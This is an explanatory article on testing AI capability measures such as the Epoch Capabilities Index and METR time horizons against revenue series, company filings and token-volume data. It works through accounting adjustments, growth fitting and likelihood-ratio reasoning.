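# Checking AI capability trends against revenue, usage and adoption data

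## What the check tests, and what its result can mean

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score successive models. The best scores, plotted by model release date, form a capability trend. AI is also now a large business, with annual revenues of tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the industry. The everyday sale, purchase and use of AI provide a second body of evidence: company accounts, volumes of text processed, logs of user requests, and surveys of workers and firms. To check a capability trend against this evidence, an analyst works out what the economic figures should look like if the measured gains are real and useful, then compares that with the actual figures.

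### Why look outside the benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Once every leading model scores near 100 per cent, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, so scores levelling off there are not evidence that progress has stopped.

Scores can also rise for the wrong reason. Test questions leak into the web text on which developers train their models, and a model can then repeat the answers without having the skill being tested. Even without a leak, scores can reflect progress in only a few fields. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in capabilities, the three measures that showed one relied heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted those fields, where a computer can mark the answers and so supply the signal for reinforcement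 learning (training by trial and reward). The gains there may be real, but it would be rash to assume the same pace for tasks such as drafting contracts.

A model can rank high on capability tests and still fall short at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

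### The two capability measures

That ranking is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch introduced in October 2025 to get round the ceiling on individual tests. It combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, with at least four scores for each model. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

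$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 100 per cent, though capability on this scale has no maximum. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Many models have scores on several benchmarks, so the fit can link an old, easy benchmark to a new, hard one through the models they share.

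The capability index has no natural unit. The equation fits exactly as well if the same constant is added to every capability and every difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are shrunk to match. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one old common-sense test, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.65. On the published index, which is scaled differently, the same model scores about 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order is meaningful, but the scale alone doesn't show whether a two-point gap is large. A single number also averages over a model's strengths. On software benchmarks alone, Lee reports that Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so a customer who wants code written could sensibly pay more for Fable 5.1 despite its lower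 overall index.

Time horizons measure AI capability in a familiar unit, time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon does not measure how long the AI system itself works. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that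 length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's new set has longer tasks, and on those with checkable answers public models now reach horizons of several working days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the figure at about a working week. METR needed the longer tasks because its older set was almost saturated. It had marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable, and even the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

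For a comparison with economic data, the growth rate of AI time horizons is a safer input than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The new tasks do not remove this worry, since most of their human times are estimates, according to Faisal. The growth rate also needs some care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

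The two measures are close to being one trend on two scales. Ho and colleagues related them by

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = \exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning that capability scores account for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 the formula gives 181 minutes, where METR measured 137. Equal steps on the index therefore correspond to equal multiples of the horizon, and a straight line in one is an exponential curve in the other. Anyone who objects that the ECI climbs steadily while revenue explodes has compared a logarithm with a quantity. An analyst has to choose the scale before asking whether two curves have the same shape.

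METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, because they are self-contained and have precise instructions and a clear test of success. Its agents did worse on messier tasks. The November additions included a task without a checkable answer, which was to design an AI evaluation that METR itself could use. According to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the results good enough. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with figures on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam derives the benchmark-based estimates from ECI scores, not direct measurement, but only a very large error would eliminate the gap.

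### From capability to payment

A higher capability score leads to revenue only through usefulness, adoption, amount of use and payment, and a gain can stall at any of these steps. Suppose an accounting firm wants a model to match invoices to payments, and errors are so costly that anything under 95 per cent accuracy creates more work than it saves. A model that improves from 60 to 85 per cent has become much more capable but is still of no use to this firm. The next model reaches 96 per cent and is useful, but the firm spends nine months on security approval before adopting it, starts with one office, and pays a price held down by competition between sellers.

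The last three links fit into an identity:

**revenue = users × use per user × price per unit**

Revenue equals the number of users times the use per user times the price per unit of use. For example, a seller with 10 million users who each consume 2 million tokens a month, at 5 dollars per million tokens, has revenue of 100 million dollars a month. (A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, in which models read, write and are usually billed.) The identity holds by definition, even for subscriptions, where the price per unit is the fee divided by the use. If a subscriber on a flat fee doubles their use, the price per unit halves and revenue stays the same. Capability is not one of the three factors, so better models can raise revenue only by changing at least one of them, and each also changes for other reasons.

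| Link | Where an analyst can see it | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, the ECI, time horizons | Whether anyone needs the work done |
| Usefulness | Usage records (logs of real interactions, sorted by task); the length of the tasks that users hand over | People who tried the system and gave up |
| Adoption | Surveys of workers and firms; payment records | How much each adopter uses |
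| Amount of use | Token counts, hours of use | Whether the output was worth anything |
| Payment | Company revenue, price lists | Which factor moved the total |

Revenue is the figure people quote most, and it is the least directly tied to capability. Two invented cases show how the two can move independently. In the first, the seller above offers the same model all year, and users rise from 10 million to 30 million as word spreads. Use per person and price per token stay the same, so revenue triples to 300 million dollars a month with no change in capability. In the second, the seller releases a model with ten times the time horizon. The same 10 million users double their use, but competition halves the price to 2.50 dollars per million tokens, so revenue stays at 100 million dollars a month. Revenue could also stay flat without a price cut if a chip shortage left the seller with no computing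 capacity to serve the extra demand.

### How much a match is worth

Capability and revenue may rise together because better models are doing more valuable work, or because customers are only now discovering what older models could do. Revenue can also increase capability, because revenue and the investment it attracts pay for the computing power used to train the next model.

A mismatch between scores and revenue is just as ambiguous. If scores rise but revenue does not, the gains may exist only on the tests, or they may be real but hidden by falling prices, a chip shortage or slow adoption. If revenue rises but scores do not, the cause may be new customers or higher prices, or the models may have improved in ways that customers notice but benchmarks near their maximum score can no longer measure.

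We call capability gains real if they made AI systems more useful for work, and hollow if they only improved test results. A match between capability trends and revenue, usage or adoption data is weaker evidence of real gains if the match was likely even with hollow ones. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the match if the gains are real, divided by its probability if they are hollow. Multiplying the prior odds that the gains are real by this ratio gives the updated odds.

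Suppose an analyst thinks AI capability gains are equally likely to be real or hollow, and predicts that AI revenue will at least double within a year. The chance of that might be 90 per cent if the gains are real and still 75 per cent if they are hollow, because a young product can spread that fast without improving. The ratio is 1.2, so a correct prediction raises the analyst's probability that the gains are real from 50 per cent to 55. A narrower prediction is that existing customers, offered a new model at a higher price per token beside the old one, will move most of their spending to it within three months. Suppose the chance of that is 60 per cent if the gains are real and 10 per cent if they are hollow. The ratio is then 6, and a correct prediction raises the probability to 86 per cent. These numbers are made up, and people will argue about any real ones, but they will be arguing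 about how much more likely the result is if the gains are real, which determines how strong the evidence is.

If revenue does not double, the ratio is 10 to 25, or 0.4, and the analyst's probability drops to 29 per cent. A failed prediction of fast revenue growth should therefore change the estimate a good deal, while a successful one should change it only a little, provided that the analyst allowed for price cuts and chip shortages when setting the probabilities.

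Several measures that match the capability trend may amount to only one piece of evidence. Revenue, token volume and adoption all rise when new users arrive, so an analyst who multiplies three ratios of 1.2 as if they were independent counts the same users three times. Agreement between the ECI and time horizons should also count for less, because both rely heavily on programming and other tasks that a computer can grade.

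This arithmetic assumes that the analyst fixed the prediction first. Anyone who has already seen the revenue figures can choose between a lag of three months or nine, one company or the whole industry, and the index or the horizon, until some pair of curves matches. Suppose a comparison has an 80 per cent chance of matching if the gains are real and a 20 per cent chance if they are hollow. If the analyst chose the comparison in advance, a match is 4 times as likely with real gains as with hollow ones. An analyst who tries five such independent comparisons and reports the best will find at least one match 67 per cent of the time with hollow gains, and almost always with real ones, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. In practice the comparisons overlap, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

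Cotra's forecast has the right form, though it concerns capability rather than revenue. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, with Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's November results come from a different set of tasks, so they do not settle the forecast. But because Cotra wrote the numbers down, anyone can still score a later measurement against them rather than against Cotra's impression in March.

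An economic prediction needs the same things and a few more: the series and its source, the lag, the treatment of price changes, and the result that would count as a failure. It must also state how capability gains convert into the economic measure, because a tenfold longer horizon does not imply tenfold revenue. A relation fitted between the ECI and past revenue only describes those years until it predicts revenue in a later one. An analyst who already knows the revenue figures for 2025 cannot make a blind prediction of them, but can still commit to a number for a quarter that companies have not yet reported.

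## Building a revenue series from company reports and filings

To score a prediction about AI revenue, an analyst needs a revenue series. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of AI models, had not published accounts before October 2026, so analysts had to piece a series together from leaks, interviews and investor presentations. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI from such sources, puts the two companies' combined run rate at 2.1 billion dollars at the start of 2024, 6.5 billion a year later, 30 billion at the start of 2026 and 105 billion by August 2026. A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. The combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and its pace in 2026 would multiply it by 7.5 over a full year.

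An analyst builds a revenue series by choosing the companies, collecting dated figures, separating run rates from recognised revenue, putting the figures on the same accounting basis, removing double counting, and fitting a growth rate. A wrong accounting decision can change the revenue figure for one company by 40 per cent, though it usually changes the growth rate much less.

### Choosing companies and collecting figures

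Epoch AI's earlier estimates of revenue in 2023 and 2024 covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because Epoch believed every other developer had earned less than $100 million in 2024. It counted only what outside customers paid for models each developer had built itself. This excludes Microsoft's income from reselling OpenAI's models and anything Google's search business gains from AI-written answers.

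Customer revenue from AI is harder to estimate for Google than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported revenue of 1.5 billion pounds for 2023, but this was payment from other parts of Google for research. Epoch AI instead estimated customer revenue from website visits, app downloads and active users, assuming that Google earned about as much per user or visit as the other two companies, to within a factor of five. The result differed from other public estimates by 48 to 85 per cent, compared with at most 15 per cent for OpenAI and Anthropic.

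The newer series by You and Bye covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it more precise but less complete. They cite an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the generative AI industry had a revenue run rate of about 175 billion dollars in June 2026, so the series leaves out a large part of the industry. Other companies that only develop models account for little of the rest, since each had revenue below 1 billion dollars a year when last measured.

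For each figure, the analyst should record the date it refers to (which may be weeks before the news story), the period it is based on, the accounting method and who supplied it. Early figures are sparse. Epoch AI found a run rate of $100 million for Anthropic in October 2023 and no other until $875 million in January 2025, so any estimates for the months between are guesses.

Leaks vary widely in quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quoted a Bloomberg figure of 16.8 billion dollars for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which was within 1 per cent of the figure the company filed five days later. In September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing 70 billion dollars. Nine days later Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at 50 billion. The two OpenAI figures differ because the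 first followed Anthropic's accounting method and the second followed OpenAI's own.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. A run rate describes the current pace, and companies have a lot of freedom in how they calculate it. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, 董's Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, explains that a company may extrapolate from a month or a quarter, or add up the value of its contracts for the next twelve months. The same account gives two examples of large gaps between revenue and run rate. Anthropic had revenue of about 4.6 billion dollars in 2025, while its run rate had passed 9 billion. OpenAI expected revenue of about 35 billion dollars for 2026 and a run rate of 70 billion by the end of that year.

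Fast growth produces gaps of this size without any exaggeration. If the run rate grows smoothly by a factor of $G$ over the year, then

$$\frac{\text{recognised revenue for the year}}{\text{run rate at the end of the year}} = \frac{1 - 1/G}{\ln G}$$

A company that grows by 20 per cent in a year recognises revenue equal to 91 per cent of its year-end run rate. Anthropic's run rate rose from 1 billion to 9 billion dollars in 2025, so $G$ is 9 and the formula gives 40 per cent, or 3.6 billion dollars. Actual recognised revenue was higher, probably because growth was faster early in the year than later. Both measures are valid, but an analyst who uses recognised revenue for one year and a run rate for the next will introduce a false jump into the series.

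Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, made it possible to check the company's run rates against its accounts. It appeared on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the exact quarterly revenue. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average run rate for that quarter, which is roughly the run rate at its midpoint.

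| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's recognised revenue (billion dollars) | Times four | Reported run rates (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.731 | 18.9 | 9 at the start, more than 27 at the end |
| Second | 11.555 | 46.2 | 47 in May |
| Third | 16.956 | 67.8 | 65 in July |

Anthropic itself made the claim for May. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that the company did not specify which part of the month it had used to calculate its run rate, so it could have chosen a favorable period. The accounts imply a run rate of 46.2 billion dollars in mid-May, so any such choice inflated the claim little, if at all. July's figure also fits. Sacra estimates a run rate of 80 billion dollars at the end of October, and a smooth rise to that level from 65 billion at the end of July passes through about 67 billion in mid-August. For the first quarter,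 You and Bye reported only that the run rate had more than tripled. A smooth rise from 9 billion to about 34 billion dollars would produce the revenue that Anthropic booked.

Outsiders can therefore trust Anthropic's run rates for 2026 more than they could at the time. OpenAI's run rates have not been tested in the same way. The company told investors that third-quarter revenue was 10 billion dollars, which implies a run rate of 40 billion in mid-August. That agrees with You and Bye's figure of just over 40 billion, but both numbers originally came from the company or from people who have seen its finances. Fourth-quarter revenue will be a better check, and it should be about 15 billion dollars if the run rate rises smoothly from 50 billion at the start of October to the 70 billion that OpenAI expects by year-end.

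### Gross and net booking

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their output through cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, but they book these sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's model, Claude, through a platform that keeps $16. Anthropic books the sale gross, recording the full $100 as revenue and the $16 as an expense. A company that books net would record $84 as revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Mills. American accounting rules permit both methods, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic argues that it is the main seller and the cloud companies are its distributors.

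The 16 dollars in the example is Anthropic's actual average fee. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained, reports that sales through Amazon and Google came to about 2.16 billion dollars in 2025, or 47 per cent of revenue. According to the same account, Reuters put the fees on these sales at about 351 million dollars. Booking the sales net of fees would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by only about 8 per cent.

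OpenAI's adjustment is much larger. Its run rate of 50 billion dollars becomes about 70 billion under Anthropic's method, which suggests that partners were keeping some 20 billion dollars a year of what customers paid. Gross revenue is the better basis for a comparison with capability, since it measures what customers were willing to pay for the model's work, whoever received the money. But it is hard to calculate from outside, and according to 董, investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately.

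Multiplying every revenue figure by 1.4 would not change the growth rate, so a constant difference in accounting method distorts growth only when the mix of companies changes. OpenAI, which books revenue net, earned nearly all of the combined revenue at the start of 2024, but by August 2026 Anthropic, which books it gross, earned about 60 per cent. You and Bye mention the difference in a note but add the figures as reported, so their total shifts from mostly net to mostly gross revenue. If OpenAI's gross revenue was always 1.4 times its net revenue, as it was in autumn 2026, the combined run rate on a gross basis rose from about 2.9 billion to 121 billion dollars, rather than from 2.1 billion to 105 billion, and average growth was about 4.2-fold a year rather than 4.5-fold. The ratio may well have been different in 2024, but only a very large difference would change the conclusion that revenue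 grew very fast.

### Removing double counting

Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant for 20 dollars a month and pays Anthropic 12 dollars of that for the model inside it. The two companies' revenues add up to 32 dollars, but the customer spent only 20. An analyst can avoid this double counting by including only the model maker's 12 dollars, which measures revenue from the models, or only the customer's 20, which also includes the value of the software around them. Either can work if the analyst uses it throughout. If the total includes both companies' revenues, it will grow faster than customer spending when more sales start to pass through app makers.

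Some customers are both final buyers and resellers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the example of Vercel, which helps developers build websites. Vercel uses Claude for its own work and also offers it to developers through its platform. Its spending on its own work is a final purchase, but its spending on serving developers may be counted again in Vercel's revenue. Its total bill from Anthropic would not show how much went to each use.

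Whether to add cloud companies' income to AI developers' revenue depends on each developer's accounting method. Anthropic's 100 dollars in the earlier example already include the platform's 16, so adding the platform's income would count those 16 dollars twice. OpenAI's net revenue excludes its partners' share, so leaving the partners out would miss part of what customers paid. The amounts are large. Microsoft reportedly had AI revenue of 13 billion dollars a year in January 2025, twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, and much of it came from selling access to other companies' models. It makes sense to settle the accounting basis before removing duplicates.

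A cloud company's "AI revenue" may also include what model developers pay to rent its computing power. Amazon and Google have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supply its computing power. When Anthropic uses that investment to rent their chips, the payment raises their cloud revenue even if no user has bought anything. A series meant to measure demand for AI should exclude such payments.

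### Fitting growth with error bars

On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line, so the usual model is

$$\ln R(t) = a + g\,t$$

where $R(t)$ is the run rate at time $t$ in years, $a$ sets its starting level, and revenue multiplies by $e^g$ each year. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$. You and Bye's first and last points are about 2.6 years apart, which gives growth of roughly 4.5-fold a year and a doubling time of five and a half months.

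Epoch AI used simulation to calculate error bars for its estimates of 2023 and 2024 revenue. It assumed that each reported figure had a 90 per cent chance of being within 30 per cent of the true value, and that its date had a 90 per cent chance of being within about two weeks of the true date. It then drew 1,000 sets of possible figures and dates, refitted the curve to each and took the spread of the results. To cover the long gap in Anthropic's reported revenue, it also tried many possible growth paths, some with most of the growth early and others with most of it late. OpenAI's revenue jumped when it began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, so Epoch AI fitted the following six months separately to keep the jump from distorting the later growth rate.

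If the same 30 per cent error applies to the August 2026 series and the two companies' errors are independent, the combined run rate is uncertain by about 22 per cent both at the start of 2026 and in August. Growth over the whole period is then between about 3.9-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The range for 2026 alone is wider, from 4.5-fold to 12-fold a year, because the same errors are spread over only seven and a half months. The lower end is no faster than growth in 2025, so the reported figures leave some doubt about whether combined growth accelerated, although Anthropic's filing removes much of the uncertainty about its half of the total.

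The combined run rate was reportedly about 55 billion dollars at the end of March 2026, nearly double its level three months earlier, and it then took about four months to double again. That might be the beginning of a slowdown, but You and Bye advise against taking calculations over such short periods literally, because the dates and amounts are too uncertain.

### The slowdown of the third quarter

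Anthropic's next results showed a much clearer slowdown, with revenue growth falling from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Someone using Anthropic's revenue to measure AI progress might have concluded that progress had slowed over the summer.

OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, grew faster after a period of slower growth, as demand picked up for its newer models and business products. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that it rose by nearly 50 per cent to 10 billion dollars in the third quarter, so second-quarter revenue must have been about 6.7 billion dollars. The first-quarter figure is missing, but "slower growth" suggests that revenue grew by between zero and 50 per cent in the second quarter. On that assumption, we can put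 limits on the two companies' combined growth.

| Growth over the previous quarter | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 0 to 50% (assumed) | nearly 50% |
| Both together | 60 to 98% | about 48% |

Combined growth slowed as well, but by much less than Anthropic's. Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue rose from between 41 and 51 per cent to 63 per cent in the second quarter, then stayed at 63 per cent in the third. Anthropic had been growing much faster than the market because it was taking share from OpenAI, and in the third quarter that stopped. In logarithms, growth in share and growth in the combined total add up exactly to Anthropic's growth. On that measure, the end of the share gains accounts for between about 40 and 85 per cent of Anthropic's slowdown, and slower growth in the combined total accounts for the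 rest. These figures mix gross and net revenue, but that has little effect on changes from one quarter to the next.

The explanations people gave at the time were mostly about competition. Mowshowitz thought the practical quality of Anthropic's models had slipped for a while compared with others. Users had disliked several versions of its Opus model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that consumption is seasonally weak in the third quarter, which nobody can check with so few years of data. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about 600 million dollars, but even without them growth would have been only about 52 per cent.

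Customers can also leave for reasons unrelated to model quality. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. That decision shifted revenue from Anthropic to OpenAI, but it isn't evidence of what either company's models could do.

Adding the two companies' revenue together cancels out a customer's switch from one to the other, like Spellbook's. It does not help when customers switch to Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon beats Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). Their spending leaves the combined series even though they still pay for AI. An industry total would be better, but Google's AI revenue is poorly known. The reasonable course is to use the two-company total for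 growth rates and a rough industry estimate to check whether the two are losing market share.

The latest run rates suggest that the slower pace continued into the autumn. Adding Sacra's estimate of 80 billion dollars for Anthropic at the end of October to OpenAI's 50 billion from earlier that month gives about 130 billion dollars, on the same mixed basis as You and Bye's series. That is 24 per cent above August, a pace that would roughly triple revenue in a year. It is much slower than the 7.5-fold pace of early 2026 and close to the growth of 2024, though two and a half months is a short period.

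*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a comparison from late November, gives revenue figures of 81 billion dollars for Anthropic and about 70 billion for OpenAI. It would be risky to add the OpenAI figure to the series before finding out whether it is gross or net. It matches both the gross figure from September and the net figure that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of the year. If it is gross, OpenAI's revenue had barely grown since September. If it is net, revenue had grown by 40 per cent in under two months.

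### How much weight revenue can bear

You and Bye call revenue AI's most important number, and there is a good case for that. Customers were paying the two companies almost 10 billion dollars a month by August 2026, and most businesses do not keep increasing their spending on a tool that doesn't help them. Revenue covers every kind of work people will pay for, including the messy tasks benchmarks leave out. It has no maximum, and a developer cannot raise it by training on leaked test questions.

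A revenue series can also put a rough limit on how long present trends can last. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye. They call it very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. Still, it means that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy, so each further year of tripling is informative.

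Retention data can show how much of a company's revenue growth comes from existing customers, which total revenue alone cannot. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold, so these older customers supplied around three quarters of it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the number of customers worth more than 100,000 dollars a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the same period. Existing customers may have spent more because the models improved, or because they rolled out the same tool to more of their staff.

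The acceleration in revenue growth in 2026 could be temporary, according to You and Bye. They suggest it happened because coding agents (systems that write and test software with little supervision) became good enough for serious use around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it to the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. If they are right, revenue and benchmarks both depend heavily on programming, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of progress in other kinds of work.

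Revenue figures can also leave out useful work entirely. Parekh notes that most people who use AI every day pay nothing for it. Companies can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and run them on their own machines. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built their Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When an app maker switches to an open-weight model, its users may get as much done as before while OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue falls. Total revenue also depends on prices and sellers' computing capacity.

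A few customers can have a large effect on a single company's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Those customers were paying for real capability, but if Anthropic bans them, its revenue will fall without any change in the models.

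## Counting tokens without mistaking them for useful work

Revenue depends on how much AI customers use and what they pay per unit. A token count measures only use, and it can include free products as well as paid ones. The interfaces through which other companies build Google's models into their own software handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier. The models did not necessarily do four times as much work, because the number of tokens a job takes depends heavily on the product's design and can change a great deal while the work stays the same.

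### What a token count includes

Input tokens are everything a model reads in one request: the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything it writes. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these reasoning tokens usually count as output, even if the user never sees them. Cached tokens are input that the provider already processed for an earlier request, so it can reuse the stored result and charge less. Different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so totals from different companies are only roughly comparable.

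A simple query takes a few hundred tokens and an agent's task can take over a million, according to Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*. An agent works in steps. The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, then reads the result and decides what to do next. It remembers nothing between requests, so at every step the software around it sends the whole history again. If the agent starts with $S$ tokens of instructions and each step adds $a$ tokens to the history, then over $n$ steps the model reads

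$$\text{input tokens} = nS + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps can use far more than twice the tokens.

### One bug fix, two designs

Suppose a company wants to fix a bug in its software. One product uses an ordinary text search to find the faulty file, then sends the model that file and a description of the bug, 8,000 tokens in all. The model replies with a 1,000-token correction. A rival product gives the whole job to an agent, which starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and takes 20 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 from the model and 1,500 from the tools. Both products fix the bug. Assume a million tokens cost 2 dollars as new input, 20 cents as cached input and 10 dollars as output.

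| | Single request | Agent | Agent relative to single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 8,000 | 48,000 | 6 times |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 532,000 | |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| All tokens | 9,000 | 590,000 | 66 times |
| Cost | 2.6 cents | 30 cents | 12 times |
| Bugs fixed | 1 | 1 | the same |

The agent uses 66 times as many tokens, mostly because it rereads the same text. The cache supplies 92 per cent of its input, a share Wong and colleagues call the cache hit rate. Cached input is cheap, so the total cost rises only 12-fold, and the average price falls from 2.89 dollars to 51 cents per million tokens. An analyst who saw only the totals might report a large rise in use and a sharp fall in prices, even though the company had fixed only one bug and the seller had not changed its list prices.

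With 40 steps instead of 20, the agent would use 1.98 million tokens, or 3.4 times as many. If agents take on longer jobs, token volume will therefore tend to grow faster than the number of steps.

The extra tokens may be useful. An agent can use them to test its own fix and find bugs that a text search would miss. But a token count alone doesn't show whether the extra reading was essential or came from a clumsy design.

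### Google's token figures

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives its token rate with its quarterly results. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in autumn 2025, and Google's *Q4 earnings call* raised the figure to over 10 billion. The next was more than 16 billion, in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, then gave about 22 billion. From the October results, Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, which gives these monthly totals:

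| Results for | Tokens per minute | Tokens per 30-day month | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7 billion | 302 trillion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion | 432 trillion | 43% |
| First quarter of 2026 | over 16 billion | 691 trillion | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 22 billion | 950 trillion | 38% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1,380 trillion | 40% |

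These growth rates could be several percentage points off, because Google rounds its figures. For example, the last two rates imply growth of 45 per cent, but Alphabet reported 40. Each rate also describes the pace around the time of the announcement, like a revenue run rate, so the monthly totals assume that pace held all month.

Google has slightly changed how it describes the measure. For three quarters it counted tokens that its own models processed "via direct API use by our customers". (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) In July 2026 Pichai said only that Google's "model APIs" were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute. O'Shei (2026) claims in a blog post, *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, that a significant part of the traffic comes from Google's own Search and Workspace products.

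That would matter a lot if it were true, but O'Shei gives no evidence, and the earlier wording excludes such traffic. Pichai also presented the July figure as a sign of demand from developers and enterprise customers. If Google had added its own products to the count in that quarter, growth should have jumped, but it slowed from 60 to 38 per cent. The measure probably stayed the same, but it still makes sense to record the exact wording beside each figure.

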